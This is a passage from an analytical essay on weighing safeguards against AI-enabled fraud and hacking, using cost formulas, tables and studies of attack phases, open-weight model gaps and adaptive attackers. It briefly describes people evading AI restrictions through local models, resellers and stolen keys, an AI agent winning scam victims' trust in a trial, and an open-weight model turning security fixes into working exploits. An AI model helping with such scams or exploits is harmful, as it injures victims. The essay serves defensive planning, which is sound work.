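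Probabilities cause a different difficulty. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25–35%. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. At 30%, the penalty is

**(1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if it happens, and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if it doesn't.**

A forecaster who said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happened. If somebody carries out a fully automated advanced attack in 2027, the NCSC's forecast will have scored worse than that. The NCSC could still be a good forecaster, because about three in ten of the events it calls unlikely should happen. Testing whether they do would require scoring many of its judgements.

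Hindsight affects which forecasts people score as well as how they score them. People pay more attention to well-known forecasts, which may be well known because they seemed to come true. The scorer also knows the outcome when deciding what a claim meant. Schneier and Raghavan's forecast looks good if the fake dating apps count as the kind of scam they had in mind, but premature if only frauds that take people's savings count.

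A warning can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts. The fear that attackers would use AI to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws may have been exaggerated, or it may have been justified and prompted people to install fixes in time to avert the damage. Brundage and colleagues and the NCSC guarded against this problem by assuming that defences would not improve, but that assumption makes a forecast hard to refute, because some defence always improves.

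Counting attempts as well as successes partly avoids the difficulty, because a quick fix lowers an attack's chance of working sooner than it discourages attackers from trying. With PHP2Shell, the millions of attempts support the forecast that attackers would move fast, even though few attempts succeeded.

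## Using the models to choose AI safeguards

AI developers, banks and police have to decide where to put safeguards even when forecasts are unreliable. A rough estimate of what each safeguard would achieve is often enough to rank the options:

**value = harm in the category × part that depends on AI × part the safeguard stops × part not displaced − burden on honest users**

Harm here means what victims lose, which can be many times what criminals gain. Harm depends on AI if it would not have happened without it. This portion is smaller than the AI share, because a scammer who had a chatbot correct a message might have fooled the victim anyway. Displacement is also measured by harm. If fraudsters who cost victims $100,000 are blocked and move to a scam that costs victims $70,000, displacement is 70%.

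Many safeguards don't involve AI systems. A bank that delays large transfers to new recipients stops some fraud whether or not the criminal used AI, so the second factor in the formula is 100%. The table compares such a delay with a restriction on AI models, using the losses that victims of investment fraud reported to the FBI in 2025. Complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of these losses, and half of that sum is assumed to have depended on AI. The percentages for harm stopped and displaced are invented.

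| | Restriction on AI models | Delay on bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Part the safeguard can reach | 3.7% | 100% |
| Part it stops | 20% | 1% |
| Part not displaced | 40% | 40% |
| Harm prevented | $25 million | $34 million |

The bank's delay prevents more harm even though it stops only one case in 100. The ranking would reverse if more than 5% of the losses depended on AI.

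Even a small burden on each honest user can cancel the benefit. If the restricted models have 100 million honest users, the restriction is worthwhile only if it costs each of them less than 25 cents a year, or about 26 seconds of time at the average US wage. Most victims never complain to the FBI, so the true harm is larger than reported and would justify a heavier burden, though nobody knows how much heavier.

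### Friction or detection

A safeguard can discourage attempts or reduce the damage from those that go ahead. The better approach depends on the attacker's margin. Suppose the two invented scams now both use AI, and a safeguard adds friction worth $0.60 to each attempt.

| Per attempt | Toll-text scam | High-payoff scam |
|---|---|---|
| Takings after detection and cash-out | $0.60 | $60 |
| Margin with AI | $0.55 | $59.50 |
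| Margin after friction of $0.60 | −$0.05 | $58.90 |
| Victims' losses | $1 | $100 |

The friction ends the toll-text scam and reduces the high-payoff one by 1%. It is therefore suited to countering mass abuse, in which attackers make a little from each of many attempts.

However, the toll-text scam ends only if the friction applies to every way of running it. If only AI developers impose it, the scammer can go back to working by hand, at $0.50 per message, and make the same $5,000 profit as before AI. A restriction on AI can remove at most the profit that AI added. This can be enough to end a scam that lost money before AI, such as a toll scam that costs $0.70 per message by hand and $0.07 with AI. Friction of $0.60 per message would turn that scammer's profit of 53 cents per message into a loss of 7 cents, and working by hand would lose 10 cents.

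Safeguards that make a service slower or more expensive for everyone also hurt honest people who use it heavily. A clinic that sends 10,000 appointment reminders a month would pay an extra $6,000 a month if phone companies added a $0.60 charge to every message. Phone companies could instead charge only the senders they can't identify.

Detection is the right safeguard against the high-payoff scam. In 100,000 attempts, 100 victims lose $200,000 each, and banks recover the money for half of them. If banks recovered it for 60 victims instead of 50, victims would save another $2 million, 20 times the total losses from the toll-text scam. The scammer would still make $47.50 per attempt, so he would have no reason to stop. Banks would have to stop more than 99.6% of the payments to make the scam unprofitable. A safeguard can thus be very valuable without deterring anyone, and a defender who judged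 it by the number of attempts would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

Raising the price of cash-out helps victims less directly. If money launderers took 60% instead of 40%, the scammer's takings would fall by a third, but each victim would lose as much as before. Closing mule accounts helps victims more, because it limits how many payments the scammer can move.

He and Loh show how a payment company can find such accounts without blocking many honest customers. They start from a weak sign of fraud, such as a phone with the manufacturer's restrictions removed. One customer with such a phone proves nothing. But if 5% of ordinary customers have one, a merchant with 1,000 payments should get about 50 from such phones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A merchant with 150 is more than 14 standard deviations above that, which chance can't explain.

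In the promotional-code fraud at Grab, a threshold of 10 standard deviations caught over 99% of known fraudsters. Raising the threshold to 40 only reduced the share of non-fraudsters among those flagged from about 9% to about 6%. In the stolen-card case, police records confirmed just 17% of the flagged users as fraudsters, but He and Loh checked others by hand and estimated that at least 87% were. A company that relied on police records alone would have rejected a good safeguard. The method would still have missed many of the card fraudsters, because only 56% of them showed the warning sign.

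He and Loh argue that companies can publish this method safely, because avoiding it would cost gangs too much. Their argument is plausible only where cash-out accounts require identity checks.

### Where AI saves hackers the most

For hacking, a defender also has to choose which step of an attack to make harder. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose a method for this, developed at Google DeepMind:

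1. Choose typical attacks. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real breaches, and picked seven types, including phishing, malware and denial of service.
2. Divide each attack into phases and find the bottlenecks, which they define as phases that take at least 10% of the attacker's resources.
3. Test an AI model on the skills those phases require.
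4. Estimate how much the model would cut the attacker's costs in each phase, and combine the results into a "cost differential score".

To find the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the resources a colleague of average skill would need to repeat, without AI, 13 major attacks such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the Equifax breach. Weaponization, which means building the malware or exploit, took an estimated 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13. Reconnaissance, or researching the target, came next with 19%.

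The researchers then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, and it solved 11. The table shows its success rate for each skill beside the cost of the phases that need that skill. The last column is a new and crude calculation, which assumes that a model with a 30% success rate removes 30% of the cost.

| Skill | Success rate | Phase | Share of attack cost | Possible saving |
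|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware development | 30% | Weaponization | 36% | 11% |
| Evading detection | 40% | Installing malware and controlling it remotely | 10% | 4% |
| Gathering information | 11% | Reconnaissance | 19% | 2% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% | Exploitation | 10% | 0.6% |

The model did best at evading detection, but help with malware would save an attacker almost three times as much as help with evasion. A developer who looked only at test scores would restrict the wrong skill first. Weaponization also happens on the attacker's own computers, where the victim's security team can't see it, so AI developers are among the few who can make it harder.

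These scores are badly out of date, since two OpenAI models took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run in late 2026. The cost shares should stay accurate for longer, but they come from some of the most damaging attacks since 2010, several of them by states. The researchers valued labour at $500,000 a year, so a gang with cheaper staff would put a larger share of its spending into equipment and a smaller share into labour-intensive phases. One main source for the 12,000 cases was Gemini use by known hacking groups, many of them state-backed, so ordinary fraudsters are probably underrepresented.

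Market prices could test the ranking. If AI mainly makes weaponization cheaper, the price of custom malware should fall relative to that of things AI is less help in producing, such as mule accounts.

### Where experts expect the most harm

Murray and colleagues estimate harm to victims instead of attackers' costs. They define each scenario by an actor, a target and a method of attack, such as a professional gang using ransomware against small companies. Actors range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. For each scenario, the researchers model the attack, estimate the yearly harm without AI, and choose benchmark tasks that indicate how capable an AI model is. Experts estimate how an AI that can solve each task would change the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges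 to produce a distribution of total harm.

In these models, an attack succeeds only if every step works, so its success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. If four steps succeed 90%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3.6% of the time. AI that doubles the 10% step's success rate doubles the attack's, while AI that makes the 90% step certain raises the attack's by only a ninth. For a defender, however, halving any step's success rate halves the attack's, so the best step to block is the cheapest one.

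With the AI of late 2025, harm from phishing by amateurs showed the largest proportional increase. AI also drew more attackers to small companies but hardly any more to large ones, as the prediction about smaller targets implies. Harm from state espionage appeared to fall, which is hard to believe, given that Anthropic had just caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code for most of the work in a spying campaign. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the AI-simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder spies and often gave ranges that were too narrow.

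A panel of human experts made its own estimates of AI's effect only for the scenario about small companies, though one expert also reviewed all the simulated experts' figures for implausible values. The panel's estimates of the increase in harm there were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The ranking of the other scenarios therefore needs further checking before anyone spends money based on it. One test would be to count attackers and attempts separately. The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of increased harm in any scenario, so if existing gangs turn out to attack far more often, the estimates are wrong.

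Reconnaissance is expensive in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey, but it isn't among the tactics where Murray and colleagues expect AI to help most. This apparent disagreement may partly reflect Murray and colleagues' assumption, in some cases, that reconnaissance always succeeds, which leaves no room for AI to improve it. Agreement between the frameworks is also weak evidence, because Murray and colleagues began with the DeepMind list of attack types and both teams favoured attacks that they already expected AI to help with.

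### Do restrictions raise criminals' costs?

Murray and colleagues left out AI developers' safeguards because determined attackers can get round them. They suggest that later versions of their model could multiply the harm by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to an AI model. That chance should differ between attackers. Hughes and colleagues found that restrictions hinder novices even though people can evade them.

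As ways around the restrictions became harder to find, some forum users turned to models they could run on their own computers. These models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware. In 2026, fraudsters also began selling novices fake access to Claude. Each of these problems adds to a criminal's cost per attempt. Hughes and colleagues conclude that restrictions have slowed the growth of large-scale abuse but won't deter motivated attackers.

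This is evidence that restrictions raise costs, not a measurement of how much crime they prevent. Novices also had many other difficulties.

Prices could be a better measure. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking what sellers charge for illicit AI services, such as fake nude images, which cost $1 each in 2023, or 83 cents each in a pack of 90. If a new restriction works, prices should rise and sales should fall. If both rise, demand has probably grown. Falling prices can also be a sign that a safeguard has disappeared. When Grok made such images for free, customers no longer needed a seller.

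The price of a service can't show how much harm it does. Someone who sells 1,000 images at $1 each earns at most $1,000, while up to 1,000 people may suffer serious and lasting distress. A developer who ranked abuses by criminals' revenue would put this one near the bottom, even though it is a good target for friction. Many casual users would give up if making an image cost money or took effort.

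Restrictions also affect honest users. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a criminal, and a filter refuses 90% of criminal requests and 1% of honest ones. The filter would refuse about 111 honest requests for every criminal one. Some of those could come from people asking whether a message is a scam, which OpenAI says is more common than scammers asking for help. Refusals therefore make most sense for requests that honest people rarely make, such as sexual images of a real person, and little sense for common ones like translating a polite email, even though scammers ask for that too.

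### Identity checks and tiered access

An identity check makes it more expensive to replace an account that a developer has closed. The friction per attempt is

**cost of a new account/number of attempts before the developer closes it.**

If a false identity costs $60 and the account lasts for 100 attempts, it adds $0.60 of friction per attempt, enough to end the AI version of the toll-text scam. Over 10,000 attempts, it adds less than a cent to each. Identity checks therefore achieve little unless the developer also watches for misuse and closes accounts quickly. He and Loh's argument about bank accounts may apply here, since each new account needs a separate identity and a large gang pays as much for each one as a small gang does.

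Having to buy a $60 identity won't stop a ransomware gang that earns about $17,000 from the average victim and needs only one account. For hacking, developers can use tiered access, which gives approved users capabilities that the public doesn't get. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which only about 200 organisations could use even after an expansion. An attacker would have had to get in through one of those organisations, and 200 customers are far easier to monitor than millions.

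Tiered access also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. It disadvantages those left out, such as small firms and independent researchers. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by giving access to security companies that serve many small clients.

Both measures verify the account's owner, who may not be the person using it. Attackers have bought access from illegal resellers and used stolen keys. A criminal who steals a key avoids the identity check that the honest customer had to complete, so developers also have to look for sudden changes in how a trusted customer's account uses a model.

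### Models that anyone can download

Restrictions on a company's own service don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

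The gap is wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026. The AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again.

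Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. Restricting closed models therefore delays misuse more than it prevents it. If a new capability would cause $10 million of harm a month, a six-month delay is worth at most $60 million, plus any harm defenders prevent by using the time to prepare. If open-weight models stay as far behind closed models at hacking as they are now, then by about the middle of 2027 one would match the OpenAI models that beat the AI Security Institute's hardest network. That is enough time to fix many flaws, but not to replace old equipment in a hospital.

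For scams, restrictions may gain even less time. The AI agent that won volunteers' trust in the romance-scam trial ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that open-weight models probably matched long ago. A gang with its own servers could switch to one of those with little loss, so most of the harm would continue there. Switching would be harder for novices without the hardware or skill to run a model.

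Some misuse doesn't require a closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with the browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If each affected user were worth $1 to a criminal, 1,000 victims would cover the cost. Restricting closed models wouldn't stop these attacks, but delivering the fixes sooner would shorten the time in which they work.

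### When attackers adapt

Data on past attacks can mislead defenders, because attackers respond to what defenders do. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *CyGATE*, make this argument about software flaws. Companies often fix flaws in order of a fixed severity score, which doesn't change when attackers change their methods. Jiang and colleagues instead rank flaws by

**(value of the system × share lost in an attack × chance of an attack)/cost of the fix.**

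The models update the chance of an attack as new information arrives. In the invented example below, fixing flaw A leads attackers to target flaw B instead, raising the chance of an attack on B from 10% to 40%.

| Flaw | Value of the system | Share lost | Chance of attack | Cost of the fix | Ratio at first | Ratio after A is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | 50% | 20% | $10,000 | 10 | – |
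| B | $200,000 | 50% | 10% | $2,000 | 5 | 20 |
| C | $400,000 | 40% | 10% | $2,000 | 8 | 8 |

A company that kept to its original list would fix C next, although B has become more than twice as urgent. The same can happen with AI safeguards. If developers block help with malware, attackers may put more effort into stolen passwords, but malware would still look like the main problem in last year's figures.

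Jiang and colleagues simulate an attacker and a defender who each guess what the other is doing. In their main model, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. This fits a theft in which the thief keeps everything, but not most AI misuse. In the toll-text scam, victims lose $20 for every dollar of the scammer's profit without AI and $2 with it, so a defender who estimated harm from the attacker's profit would spend too little.

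No model can predict every way attackers will respond to a safeguard, but defenders can limit the damage from a wrong prediction by introducing the safeguard in some places first. They can then compare losses there with losses in similar places that don't have it, and check whether losses rise elsewhere. This gives them a measured rate of displacement to use in the decision rule instead of an assumed one. The method works for frequent crimes such as scam texts, which provide enough cases to compare within weeks.

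### When attackers don't care about cost

The worst outcomes may come from people who want to cause destruction and will spend almost anything to do it. Adding $0.60, or even $60,000, to their costs would stop few of them. The decision rule still applies in principle, but its result depends almost entirely on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. Suppose AI creates a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that halves that chance is worth $50 million a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, the same safeguard is worth $500,000 a year.

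Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, rather than the average harm. A developer could set a limit on that chance and withhold a capability until tests and safeguards give good reason to think the risk is below the limit. The developer would still have to judge how many people would attempt an attack that harmful, but this approach prevents many small frauds from outweighing a rare catastrophe just because there is better data on the frauds.

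For these attackers, safeguards have to make the attack fail, for instance by withholding the most dangerous capabilities or by detecting preparations. The open-weight gap matters most for them. A fraudster who gets a new capability six months late has lost six months' income, but someone planning a single act of sabotage can wait, so delaying that person helps only if defenders use the time to remove the weakness.
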